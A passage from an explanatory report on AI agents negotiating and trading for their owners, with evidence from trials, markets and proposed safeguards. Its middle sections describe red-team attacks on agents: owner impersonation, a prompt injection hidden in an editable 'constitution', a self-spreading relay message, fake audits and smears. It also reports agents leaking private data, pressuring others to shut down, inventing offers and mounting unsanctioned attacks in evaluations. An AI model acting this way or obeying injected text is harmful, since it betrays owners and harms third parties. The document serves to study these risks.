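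The trial also took place under mild conditions. The participants were volunteers who worked together, were spending their employer's money and in some cases cared about how their colleagues saw them. A used-car dealer who will never meet the customer again has more reason to exploit an advantage. Anthropic writes that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Every agent ran on a model from Anthropic, which published the results. One week of trading with $100 can't show whether small losses would build up over years.

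A frontier model could still serve its owner badly. In the real run, an Opus agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had. The agents knew only what they had learned in a short interview and could not ask for more information. In Project Swap, where employees ranked ten books, an agent's ranking agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, against 50% for guessing. Anthropic attributes most of that market's shortfall to what the agents didn't know about their owners, rather than to how they traded.

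### Agents that obeyed the wrong person

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week trial in which twenty AI researchers tried to cheat agents, which nobody had tried in Project Deal. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging, memory and other tools. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord, and could run commands and edit its own instructions. Four used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

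The report describes eleven cases in which agents failed and several unsuccessful attacks. It doesn't estimate how often agents fail, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and did not record every unsuccessful attempt. They also gave untrusted people direct access to the agents, which OpenClaw advises against.

Many of the requests that succeeded looked like ordinary office work. One researcher told an agent called Ash that an email had gone missing, accused it of a privacy breach and said time was short. He then asked for a list of recent emails, supposedly to speed up the search. Ash sent him details of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later sent the full text of nine.

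Another agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a Social Security number when a researcher asked for it directly. When he asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis sent it, including the Social Security number, bank account and medical details, apparently without recognising that the email was sensitive too. The researchers had invented the owner and planted this information, but a real inbox could easily contain the same things.

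Other attacks relied on impersonating the owner. A researcher changed his Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. In their existing channel, Ash noticed that his permanent user ID was wrong and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel. Ash could not see the earlier conversation there and accepted him as its owner. It followed his instructions to delete its memory and settings files and give him administrative access.

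Ash was therefore able to detect the trick, but it did not repeat the check in the new channel. A more capable model might have done so. Ordinary software could also have compared the ID every time, whichever model the agent used.

After the two weeks ended, a researcher used the same impersonation to get Ash to spread a false accusation against a named person. Ash emailed everyone on its contact list, and within minutes several recipients were asking the researcher about the message. Such an accusation would harm someone who had no agent in the encounter.

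In the most elaborate attack, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, then added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in special ways. This was a prompt injection, planted in a document that Ash had learned to consult for rules.

On one of these holidays, Ash emailed another agent, Flux, to try to manipulate it into shutting down. Ash also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and it sent Jarvis the link without being asked. Ash refused the instructions about half the time, but the researcher reworded them after each refusal until it complied. Ash and Flux ran on the same model and had no conflict until an outsider created one, which neither agent's owner wanted.

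Pressure alone was sometimes enough to make an agent comply. After Ash published a post that named six researchers without their consent, one of them complained and rejected each remedy Ash offered as inadequate. Ash removed the names from its memory, showed him internal files and finally agreed to leave the server, then told other users that it would no longer respond. It refused to delete its whole memory file. The pressure stopped working when Ash's owner told it that the server was Ash's and that Ash could remove anyone who wanted it to leave. Shapira and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful and responsive to distress made this attack possible.

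These attackers were people, so they didn't need a stronger AI model than the agent they were attacking. They were AI researchers, which few strangers will be, but changing a display name or asking for a whole email takes no special expertise. Successful attacks did more harm because the agents had unrestricted access to their machines.

### Agents that refused or warned each other

The same agents resisted other attacks. Ash refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even when a researcher insisted that it was a harmless exercise. Jarvis, which had given away the bank account number, refused to change it in the stored emails, although it had the access to do so. One agent refused to post a fake system update containing hidden instructions for other agents, after decoding the instructions and recognising an attempt to steal data. It refused again when the researcher put similar instructions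 in an image. It also refused more than fourteen versions of a request for restricted technical information that used fake system tags and role-play.

Most of the worst failures came from agents running Kimi K2.5, but the two models can't be fairly compared because the researchers did not try the same attacks on every agent and gave Ash far more attention than the others. The Opus 4.6 agents, Doug and Mira, also failed. They listed and transferred files for a researcher who was not their owner, and kept ever-longer records of her conversations at her request. When she sent more than ten emails with large attachments, the owner's mail server stopped working.

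Doug and Mira ran on the same model and had the same owner, but when the researcher asked each to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. Later, their owner reminded both to check their email, and they used a shared channel to post summaries of what they had done. Doug recognised the request in Mira's summary and warned Mira that the researcher was using "the same pattern on both of us." Mira agreed to refuse such requests in future.

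This is one of the few cases where contact between agents protected an owner. However, the researchers found no record of the new rule in Mira's memory files, so the rule may not have lasted into the next conversation. These agents also readily passed on bad advice, as when Ash shared the link to its corrupted constitution.

Agreement between two agents can also be misleading. A researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira from his own address, claimed to be their owner and said an impostor had stolen the owner's accounts. Both correctly rejected the claim, but they confirmed their decision by asking the owner's Discord account whether the email was genuine. If the story had been true, the thief would have controlled that account and given the same answer. They then praised each other's caution, and neither noticed that they had both relied on the same account.

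### One message through a network

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on a much larger group of more than 100 agents, each acting for a person on an internal platform. They ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5, and a timer activated them every few minutes. The agents could post on a forum, send private messages, trade goods and pay each other. By the time of the tests, they had been talking for weeks and had built reputations through votes from other agents.

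For one test, the researchers gave six agents access to their owners' wallets and private data. They then sent one agent a message, presented as a relay game, with instructions to look up its owner's private wallet data, send it back, choose another agent from the directory and pass on the instructions. All six agents complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached limits on how many actions they could take.

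Every victim became an attacker in turn, without intending harm. The message also triggered more than 100 calls to language models, which the victims' owners had to pay for. It would have cost the attacker almost nothing, and better reasoning by the attacker would have added little after the first step, because the victims carried out the rest of the attack.

The test used only six of the platform's agents, so it can't show how far the message would have spread among all of them. Each agent passed it to just one other, so a single refusal would have stopped it. If each agent had an independent one-in-five chance of refusing, all six would comply only about a quarter of the time. A message that told each agent to contact five others would be much harder to stop.

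Information also leaked through agents that had not been told they were part of an attack. The researchers gave one agent details of its owner's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact. They then told a second agent that it was the first one's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about its setup and report back. The second agent wrote its own friendly questions, which did not mention the attacker. Over five messages, the first agent disclosed all four kinds of information, and the second agent passed them on.

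The first agent might have been more suspicious of a stranger, but it had little reason to distrust a polite colleague that had also accepted the story as true. To detect the attack, someone would have had to trace the messages across both agents, and neither owner could see the messages of the other's agent.

### False agreement

An attacker can also exploit an agent's attempts to be careful. In another of Microsoft's tests, the attacker registered three accounts with official-sounding names. Each contacted the same agent about an invented audit and named the other two as people who could confirm it. One victim received all three messages within eight seconds. It replied with the names of five agents it had exchanged private messages with, along with a summary of each conversation and the number of messages. Another victim added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions.

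In Anthropic's test of lying scouts, the agents could catch the liar because honest scouts contradicted it. In this case, the victim consulted only sources that belonged to the attacker, so comparing their answers more carefully would not have helped. The victim needed to ask someone the attacker had not suggested, such as its own owner.

The attacker's advantage came from numbers, and it needed only three free accounts. Numbers also helped in a smear campaign. The attacker persuaded one agent to post a false warning about another and nudged a few more to support it. Forty-two agents left 299 comments on the post, and some agents invented evidence. The agent that posted the warning wrote 108 of the comments. Its owner had neither written nor approved the post. One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and got more downvotes than upvotes.

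### Early resistance

Some agents rejected the false audit, and one replied that "a chorus is not a credential." A few others became more cautious over time without specific instructions. One of them began to post regular warnings about suspicious content, although its instructions contained only a general request to protect its owner's private data.

Another agent wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the most popular posts on the platform. Other agents later used its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research reports that some new agents picked up these norms before facing any of the attacks. An agent may therefore be safer because of what other agents have experienced, much as Mira was because of Doug, even if its own model is no better than theirs.

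But only a small number of agents started this, and Microsoft doesn't say how much the success of attacks fell. It also doesn't break down the results by model, so we can't tell whether agents on GPT-5 resisted more often than those on GPT-4o. The smear had spread through the same forum as the manifesto, and agents that adopt a popular post's advice about privacy might adopt a popular falsehood just as readily.

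## Records of automated agents already at work

Trials with language-model agents last days or weeks. Simpler programs with different owners have dealt with each other for years on stock exchanges, blockchains, shopping sites and Wikipedia, and some of these systems keep records of every encounter. We can use these records to see who gains when one owner's software is faster, better placed or more active than another's. We can't learn much about persuasion from them, because the programs mostly follow fixed rules and can't hold a conversation.

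### Races on the stock exchange

A firm that offers to sell shares at a fixed price has to withdraw the offer when news makes the shares worth more. Suppose it is offering shares at £10.00 and the price on another exchange jumps to £10.02. Traders call it sniping when someone buys at £10.00 before the firm cancels, gaining 2p a share at the firm's expense.

Ordinary trading data show only the winner of such a race, because they don't record failed attempts to buy or cancel. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead used about 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, covering the UK's 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days in 2015. The messages included replies telling traders that they were too late. The researchers counted a race when at least two traders tried to take or cancel offers at the same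 price, some succeeded and some failed, and the second trader acted too soon to be reacting to the first. The gap could be at most 500 microseconds.

An average company among the 100 largest had 537 races a day in its shares, about one a minute. If the messages had arrived at random, only about four pairs a day would have been that close together. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. The races in one company's shares lasted less than a twentieth of a second a day in total but accounted for about 22% of trading by value.

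Six firms won 82% of the races. They also accounted for 87% of the losses, because they were usually racing each other. Luck can decide a race between closely matched firms, since in about 4% of races the message that reached the exchange first lost because of tiny random delays in the exchange's computers.

Slower traders did much worse. For every £1 of shares that they took from the top six firms in races, the six took about £4.50 of shares from them. Four of the six specialised in taking shares, and in races these four took about five times as much as they offered.

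The average race was worth only about £2, and the winner lost money in roughly a fifth of races. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races were worth about £60 million a year in the UK and, by extrapolation, $5 billion a year in share trading worldwide. Other investors bear much of this cost, because traders who post offers protect themselves against sniping by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. The researchers put the cost at about 50p on a £10,000 trade, or 17% of what investors pay because of that gap. They think households saving for retirement need not worry about it, but that large investors lose significant sums. They also note that the move from human to electronic trading made trading cheaper overall.

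The stronger agent here was the faster one, and firms bought speed with microwave links, specialised hardware and computers placed next to the exchange's own. Everyone could see the same news, so understanding it better gave no advantage. Language-model agents usually take seconds to answer, which is far too slow for these races. A closer parallel for them is a seller's agent that leaves a camera listed at $450 after the going price has risen to $500. Whichever buyer's agent notices first gets the bargain, even if it negotiates badly.

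### Predatory bots on blockchains

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together. On Ethereum, one of the largest, people can trade through programs called smart contracts, and others can often see a trade before it takes effect. Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019), in *Flash Boys 2.0*, documented bots that watched for ordinary users' trades and paid higher fees to have their own trades processed first. The bots also bid against each other for priority, which pushed the fees up.

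One way to profit is a "sandwich" attack. Suppose a user is about to spend $10,000 on a digital token. A bot buys the token first and pushes the price up by 1%, the user buys at the higher price, and the bot then sells. The user gets about $100 less in tokens than they would have without the bot.

Some users try to avoid this by sending their trades through private channels, but attackers still reach some of them. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) counted 2,932 such attacks in November and December 2024, and estimated the victims' losses at about $409,000, or roughly $130 per trade, and the attackers' profits at about $294,000. One address fell victim 28 times.

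*No Place to Hide* (2026) examined 30,607 sandwich attacks on supposedly protected Ethereum trades. Seven bots carried them out, mostly one after another, and similarities in their code and deployment history indicate that they all had the same owner. The bots had to give up part of their gross profit in fees, 53% and 86% for those active in 2024 and 30% and 37% for the two that ran into 2026.

Many other bots make little or nothing. *There Will Be Spam* (2026) found that 75% of the Ethereum bots it studied were profitable when only successful trades were counted. But among bots that send speculative trades in the hope of catching a price difference, the number in profit fell from 7,774 to 2,454 after costs in one comparison.

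What a bot can see also matters, because even a clever one gains little if it can't see the trade it wants to exploit. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) looked for attacks on cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum, where pending trades are private. Most of the suspicious patterns produced small losses, and the researchers conclude that the vast majority were not deliberate attacks.

Predatory bots can also become victims. Yang, Yaish and colleagues (2025), in *Insecurity Through Obscurity*, found 104 attacks on trading bots that cost the bots' owners about $2.76 million in total. The attacks exploited bots that would move money in any transaction their owner had started. An attacker set up a contract that looked harmless, and when the owner's software traded with it, the contract called the bot and requested a transfer of its funds. The bot checked that the transaction had started from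 its owner's address, then sent the money.

Yang and colleagues also built a tool to search for such weaknesses. It flagged 1,046 of 6,554 bots, and the researchers produced working attacks on 394 of those, testing the attacks on an isolated copy of Ethereum. Many owners had kept their code secret, and some had scrambled it, but this could hide flaws from ordinary checking tools without removing them. Even a bot that was good at taking other people's money could therefore be vulnerable to theft.

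A much larger loss came from control over the order of transactions. In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took $25 million from predatory bots, about nine times the total from the 104 attacks. They ran a validator, one of the computers that take turns assembling the next batch of Ethereum transactions. During its turn, a validator has great freedom over what goes into the batch. Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and money laundering, and their first trial ended in November 2025 with a deadlocked jury. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that a judge acquitted them a year later. The brothers controlled part of the system the bots traded on, so a better trading strategy alone might not have protected the bots' owners.

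Prompt injection exploits a flaw much like the one in the phishing attacks. A language-model agent may also carry out a stranger's request because it arrives in the middle of a task its owner started. Position could matter to shopping agents too, since a marketplace that handles their offers and also sells its own goods can see what buyers are willing to pay before its rivals can. But we can't use the blockchain figures to estimate how often language-model agents would lose money in these ways, because a smart contract runs the same code every time, while a language model may notice that something is wrong.

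### Faster and slower pricing software

Slower pricing software has not necessarily hurt online sellers. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices of allergy medicines from Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens between April 2018 and October 2019. They labelled the retailers A to E without revealing which was which. The last column shows their estimate of each retailer's extra profit compared with a market in which all five set prices at the same time.

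| Retailer | How often it could change prices | Price of the same product compared with A | Estimated extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Within the hour | – | 22.0% |
| B | Within the hour | 7% higher | 6.4% |
| C | Once a day | 10% higher | 11.1% |
| D | Once a week | 28% higher | 4.5% |
| E | Once a week | 33% higher | 3.8% |

The fast retailers reacted to the slow ones. In the three days after D changed a product's price, A changed its price for that product 13% more often than it otherwise would have, and B 34% more often.

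Slower retailers can gain as well. If D cuts a price on Sunday, A can undercut it within a few days, and D can't respond until the following Sunday. D therefore has less to gain from a price cut and keeps its price high. A then only needs to stay somewhat cheaper, and both earn more than they would if neither could react to the other.

In Brown and MacKay's model, this raises average prices by about 5%. If the same effect applied to the roughly $6 billion of personal-care products that the five retailers sell online each year, shoppers would lose around $300 million a year. Buyers' agents might reduce the loss by finding A's lower price, but even A charges more than it would if all five set prices at the same time.

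Brown and MacKay found the price gaps in real data but estimated the profits with a model. They assumed that all five retailers had the same costs, and they used Google searches as a stand-in for market shares. Some of the price gap may also reflect shoppers' loyalty or convenience, although the model makes some allowance for differences in demand.

Giving every retailer equally fast software would not necessarily help shoppers. Brown and MacKay show that if all sellers can react to each other at once, simple pricing rules can keep prices as high as a cartel would, without any agreement. This finding probably applies to language-model agents too, since they can read competitors' prices and follow such a rule. It is also consistent with Anthropic's simulation, in which sellers matched each other's public prices to the penny.

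Simple pricing rules can also fail in ways that benefit nobody. Brown and MacKay mention two Amazon sellers whose software set the price of a book based on each other's price. One seller charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, and the rival charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Each round of updates therefore raised the price by about 27%, and it eventually reached nearly $24 million. Neither program was exploiting the other, and a maximum price in either one would have stopped the increase.

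### Bots that undo each other's edits

Wikipedia's volunteers run bots that fix links, remove vandalism and update notices. Sometimes one bot undoes another's edit by restoring an earlier version of the page, which Wikipedia calls a revert. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) studied reverts in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. On the English edition, each bot reverted other bots an average of 105 times, compared with 3 times for humans reverting other humans. The researchers concluded that even bots built to improve Wikipedia could end up pointlessly undoing each other's edits for years.

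They also pointed out that bots make far more edits than people do, and that a smaller share of bot edits than human edits were reverts. Most of the apparent disagreement involved bots that maintained links between language editions.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the analysis and examined what the bots were doing. One supposed fight concerned the article on relations between Japan and the United States. In 2009, Xqbot updated a link to the article after human editors changed the dash in its title. Seven months later, DarknessBot changed the link back because editors had restored the old title. Both bots were running the same code to keep links correct, and neither was opposing the other.

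Geiger and Halfaker found about 562,000 cases in which one bot reverted another on an article across seven language editions of Wikipedia. In 94% of them, the reverted bot never reverted back. About 1.5% belonged to exchanges with more than two reverts between the same pair on one article. On the English edition, they identified 1.4% of the reverts as part of genuine fights, although they may have missed some. About 96% of all the reverts came from fixing links and redirects.

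Both researchers were long-standing Wikipedia contributors, and one worked for the foundation that runs the site, so they may have been inclined to defend it. But they published their data and code, and their finding about links agrees with what Tsvetkova and colleagues had seen.

Most of the real conflicts between bots were accidental. In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references that it was supposed to repair. AnomieBOT kept restoring them, and the two bots reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages. Their owners agreed about what the bots should do, and CyberBot II's developer fixed the bug after other editors reported it.

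In a slower conflict, Mathbot and FrescoBot used different formats for links in lists of mathematical topics. FrescoBot changed the links every month or two, and Mathbot changed them back at its next daily update. Because Mathbot ran more often, its version stayed in place almost all the time from April 2010 to October 2012. A developer ended the conflict after someone noticed it.

Mathbot ran every day, but this did not help its owner in a later argument with other editors over which pages the lists should link to. After two months and 17,500 words of debate, they agreed that Mathbot would follow Wikipedia's general rules in the main lists and keep separate lists for mathematicians elsewhere.

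Wikipedia's bots need approval before they edit articles, administrators can block them, and their owners usually want the same thing. Commercial agents will often lack these conditions. Two firms whose agents share a database may have no one to appeal to. As on Wikipedia, though, agents that repeatedly overwrite each other's files may be doing ordinary maintenance, and researchers would need to know the agents' instructions before calling it a conflict.

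### Language-model agents in use

There is much less evidence about language-model agents in real use. Liang and Xu report that Walmart uses negotiating agents from a company called Pactum to handle small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that Boeing and BP use procurement software from other vendors. For this they mostly cite the vendors' own websites, and vendors have much more reason to publicise good deals than bad ones.

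Liang and Xu do not say which models these systems use. They add that working procurement systems also include approval rules, cost databases and human sign-off. So if a supplier got poor terms from such a system, it would be hard to know whether the cause was a better model, stricter rules or Walmart's buying power.

Moltbook, a social network for agents, had nearly ninety agents for every human owner that researchers could identify. Two agents that argue or promote each other there may well belong to the same person, so counting posts wouldn't show how often different owners' interests conflict or which owner gains.

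Reports of serious incidents mostly concern attacks on people or companies. Anderson discusses three in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. In 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents carried out an unsanctioned cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. In another evaluation, run by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. In the third case, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group used Claude agents in an espionage campaign.

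According to Anderson, the institute also reported that copies of Mythos 5 coordinated with other agents across test runs through public code repositories, and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. The incident shows that an agent may put pressure on someone outside its test, in this case a project's maintainer. Because the maintainer was not another agent, the incident can't show whether a weaker agent would have given in.

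None of the three incidents was a contest between agents known to differ in ability. The clearest examples of one owner's agent manipulating another's still come from staged trials, such as Microsoft's test in which one agent extracted medical details from another.

Many encounters probably go unreported. A firm whose agent has found a profitable weakness in its competitors' agents has good reason to keep it secret, and the losing owners may not notice. In Project Deal, people with weaker agents did not rate their deals as less fair. Developers and victims may also report dramatic attacks more readily than many slightly bad deals, so published incidents could overstate the share of encounters that turn hostile and understate the money lost in ordinary deals.

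The London researchers could measure races because the exchange had kept the losers' messages as well as the winners'. Negotiations between companies' agents leave similar records, but each company usually keeps its own. To study these negotiations, an outsider would need both sides' logs and the names of the models.

Even complete logs would lack a comparison group. Suppose a retailer's agent negotiates discounts with its suppliers, and the suppliers with weaker agents give larger discounts. Their weaker agents might be the reason, but those suppliers might also be smaller firms that depend more on the retailer's business. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to assign stronger and weaker agents at random to similar suppliers and compare the contracts.

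## Safeguards that have been proposed or tested

The simplest protection for a weak agent is ordinary software that checks each deal before it takes effect. If a buyer will pay at most $500 for a camera, a program outside the language model can block any payment above $500. A more capable counterparty can't get around the limit by persuasion, because the program only compares two numbers. Researchers already use such checks in experiments, as Liu and colleagues did with their simulated seller.

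A check like this would stop the loss-making deals that weaker models accepted in simulated negotiations, if the owner could work out the right limit. That is easier for a camera than for a supply contract, where the most a buyer should pay depends on how many units it expects to sell.

But the check would still let the buyer's agent pay $490 when a better agent would have paid $450. The weakest buyers in the simulations by Zhu and colleagues overpaid by 2%. An owner who spends $20,000 a year through an agent like that would lose about $400 annually. The simulated phone buyer lost as much in a single purchase. A spending limit would have stopped that purchase, but not small overpayments within budget.

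Software could catch some bad deals by comparing each price with what other sellers charge. This should work for a new phone but not for a broken folding bike, which has no standard price. It would also fail if the sellers' agents had all raised their prices together.

Reid and colleagues advise owners to require human approval for high-value or irreversible deals. In their example, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware. While the agent negotiates over several days, a manager corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000. A second check just before the purchase would have prevented this.

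Approval takes time, so many owners will require it only for purchases above a certain amount. With a threshold of $1,000, an agent could make a thousand $50 purchases without anyone reviewing them. Pan and colleagues found that approval may also do little to improve the price unless the owner gives advice as well.

### How hard an agent should push

Developers can also change how agents treat each other. In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers fight for a client while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish account of the story, describes several ideas under discussion. The user might sign a document setting out the agent's task and rules, much like a power of attorney. Anthropic is also considering how often an agent should check in with its owner during a negotiation,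 and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". These ideas are only possibilities, since the details come from unnamed people and Anthropic declined to comment.

Some published rules for AI models already cover part of this problem. In its constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. Under this rule, an agent could open with a very high price but could not invent a rival buyer. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to treat text that arrives through tools as information rather than instructions, which should help when a counterparty's email contains a prompt injection. Neither rule guarantees good conduct, and Claude Opus 5 still invented offers in the vending-machine simulation.

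Owners may lose little by telling their agents to be fair. In Project Swap, Anthropic's book-trading trial with 201 employees, half the agents were told to be ruthless. The other half were told to try to get everyone, not just their owner, a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading from Haiku to Opus produced a gain of about 0.12, six times as large. However, the participants were colleagues swapping books, and ruthlessness might help more in a salary negotiation.

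The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* that some cooperative agents knowingly accepted books their owners had ranked lower so that every agent could get one. Many owners would not mind this when the book is free, but if the agent were spending their money, they would probably want it to ask first. A signed mandate could set how much the agent may give away.

Developers also have to make agents hard to cheat, which can conflict with making them honest, as Anthropic found with Opus 4.7.

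Project Swap's researchers compare agents with human representatives such as American stockbrokers, who have to seek the best available price for a client. That duty would be easier to enforce for shares, which have public prices, than for used goods. Brokers and advisers also have to pass licensing exams, and the researchers suggest that agents may need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their clients. A licence could keep the worst agents out of the market, but two licensed agents could still differ greatly in skill.

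### Identity, reputation and enforceable promises

Owners can also agree on rules with each other. Reid and colleagues list several measures against deceptive bargaining, most of them familiar from human markets, but do not test them.

Many of these measures depend on knowing who owns an agent, and payment companies have begun to provide part of that information. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks see when an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. This makes fraud easier to trace but does not show whether the agent paid too much.

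A reputation system records how agents have behaved, but an agent with a bad record can return under a new name, and one owner can register many agents that praise each other. Reid and colleagues suggest giving each person only one basic credential, so that all of that person's agents can be traced to them. They add that language models tend to give praise too much weight when they summarise reputations. As of August 2026, they knew of no working system that dealt with both problems.

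Even an accurate record can mislead. An agent could make fifty honest $20 sales, then take a $5,000 deposit and deliver nothing. Reid and colleagues call this "last-mile betrayal".

Smart contracts could make some promises enforceable. For example, a contract could hold the buyer's $450 until a courier confirms that the camera has arrived. But the contract can't verify that the camera works, and an attacker may find a flaw in its code, as has happened to many owners of blockchain trading bots.

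Reid and colleagues also suggest that owners agree in advance on an arbitrator, what counts as evidence and a period for cancelling expensive deals. Each owner would digitally sign its agent's records, which would let the other side detect later changes but would not prove that the records are true. These measures suit large losses better than small ones, since hardly anyone would go to arbitration because an agent overpaid by $9 for a camera.

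Rival owners could share one agent instead of each using their own. Shared agents did better than separate ones in some simulations, but both owners would have to trust the agent with their secrets.

### Why controls weaken without a shared authority

The framework by Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, divides systems of agents into three tiers according to how much authority the agents share.

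| Tier | Who can set rules for both agents | What an owner can do about a bad deal |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | The organisation that runs every agent | Reverse it |
| Federated governance | A marketplace, or the owners by agreement | Use the agreed cancellation or dispute process |
| Open environment | Nobody | Ask the other owner to undo it, or go to court |

Reid and colleagues compare the middle tier to a flight from Sydney to Singapore. The flight involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because both countries follow a shared framework. A marketplace can provide a similar framework for agents by requiring owners to identify themselves, test their agents together and share information about failures.

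In an open environment, these measures apply only to owners who adopt them voluntarily, and a dishonest owner has good reason not to. Credentials are also hard to revoke once other agents rely on them, because no central provider can notify all of those agents. Credentials that expire quickly would help, but they are inconvenient for agents that run for months.

Websites once had a similar problem. Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues security certificates automatically, helped make secure connections nearly universal. Reid and colleagues write that agents have no equivalent and that nobody has taken on building one.

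One recommendation for open environments is to assume that any counterparty may be hostile. Its proponents cite WOLF, a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which agents playing the deceivers won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced when competent people play it. An owner can give an agent few tools and a narrow task, which makes it safer but less useful, or let it do more but deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards.

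The tier depends on where an owner sends an agent, not on how capable the agent is. The owner of a weak agent can therefore keep it inside a well-run marketplace, but may miss cheaper offers elsewhere.

### A separate economy for agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes markets built for agents. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another. They classify these economies by whether someone designed them and by how easily events inside them affect the human economy. They expect that, without a change of course, a large agent economy will emerge by accident, with few barriers between it and the human economy.

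A separate currency for agents, with rules on exchanging it for ordinary money, would act as a barrier between their trading and the wider economy. If that trading caused a sudden crash, less of the damage would spread. The barrier can't be complete, because agents that could never buy anything real would be useless. No single company could maintain it alone, because it depends on what all the others do.

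A separate currency could also reduce inequality. The researchers, drawing on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, suggest giving every user's agent the same number of credits to bid for shared resources, such as computing power. If two agents want the same holiday booking, the agent whose owner cares less about it could give way in return for credits, then spend them on something that matters more to its owner. Ideally, no user would prefer another's purchases and leftover credits to their own.

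Equal credits don't make agents equally skilled, as the researchers acknowledge. If each agent has 100 credits and a weak one bids 80 for something it could have had for 35, it has only 20 left instead of 65. People without agents would also need some other way to take part. The scheme covers only what is sold in the designed market, so it wouldn't help someone whose agent is buying a used camera from a stranger for dollars.

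A designed economy also needs someone to make its rules. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) starts from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that a representative acting with authority binds the person represented. By this reasoning, an owner authorises each deal its agent makes within its instructions. But thousands of agents can settle on going prices and standard terms that no owner approved. Baronchelli cites an experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer in which selling agents learned to charge more than the competitive price. Small, harmless-looking changes to the wording of their instructions affected how far prices rose.

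Baronchelli expects a few platforms to each control their own agents, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He would rather divide powers among institutions, as markets do, than rely on the single ruler Hobbes saw as the cure for disorder. On a stock market, for example, the exchange runs the trading, a regulator can investigate it and a court can order compensation. His test is whether someone harmed by an outcome that many agents produced can reach a person with the authority to correct it.

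This would be useful where no single agent did anything wrong, as when sellers match each other's public prices. But people have to know about a harm before they can complain. As Baronchelli points out, an owner can see the deal an agent got but not the one a better agent might have got. A regulator with access to many owners' records would be more likely to notice a pattern. This argument relies on an analogy with existing markets, and nobody has yet tested it on markets run by agents.

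### Giving everyone a capable agent

The most direct response to unequal agents is to give better ones to people who lack them. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", under which every citizen would be entitled to a minimum level of help from AI agents. A government could run a public agent or subsidise private ones. They also suggest open technical standards, so that a large platform can't shut out other companies' agents, and a legal duty for public agents to act only in the user's interest. They present these ideas as research questions, not tested policies.

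Subsidies would be expensive. Agents for ten million people would cost $2.4 billion a year at $20 a month, the price of the ChatGPT plan that includes Dots. Sharp and colleagues warn that if the government bought all the agents from one company, the purchase could also strengthen that company's hold on the market.

Someone would have to decide what the minimum is. Sharp and colleagues suggest asking citizens' assemblies which gaps between agents are unacceptable. They note that societies already tolerate large differences in access to lawyers and financial advisers, so people may disagree about whether agents should be treated differently. A government would also have a conflict of interest if its public agent helped people claim benefits from that government.

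Raising the minimum quality of agents might simply move the competition to a higher level. In Liang and Xu's simulated supply negotiations, moving both sides from GPT-5-mini to the more capable GPT-5.2 did not raise the buyers' share. People with more money could still buy better agents than the minimum, or run many more of them.

Even so, a minimum could prevent serious mistakes. Mid-tier models made almost none of the loss-making contracts in the same study, so an owner who upgraded from an older model would gain something even if richer owners upgraded too. A minimum would also help people who have no agent. According to Colliander, Michelle Vaccaro, who led the negotiation competition, told the Financial Times that powerful models could give negotiating skill to people who have never been able to afford a representative. She added that the gap could widen if the strongest agents go mainly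 to those with the most resources.

Governments could try to limit the strongest agents. Sharp and colleagues warn that such limits could hold back innovation, and that heavy regulation could lead companies to withdraw from smaller countries. People there might then have no agent, which could be worse than having an imperfect one.

### Who is responsible for a bad deal

Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that the policy and legal frameworks for AI that makes deals on people's behalf did not yet exist. *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*, an article on a legal technology site, asks whether responsibility lies with the organisation that deploys the agent, the company that provides the AI or the person who wrote its instructions.

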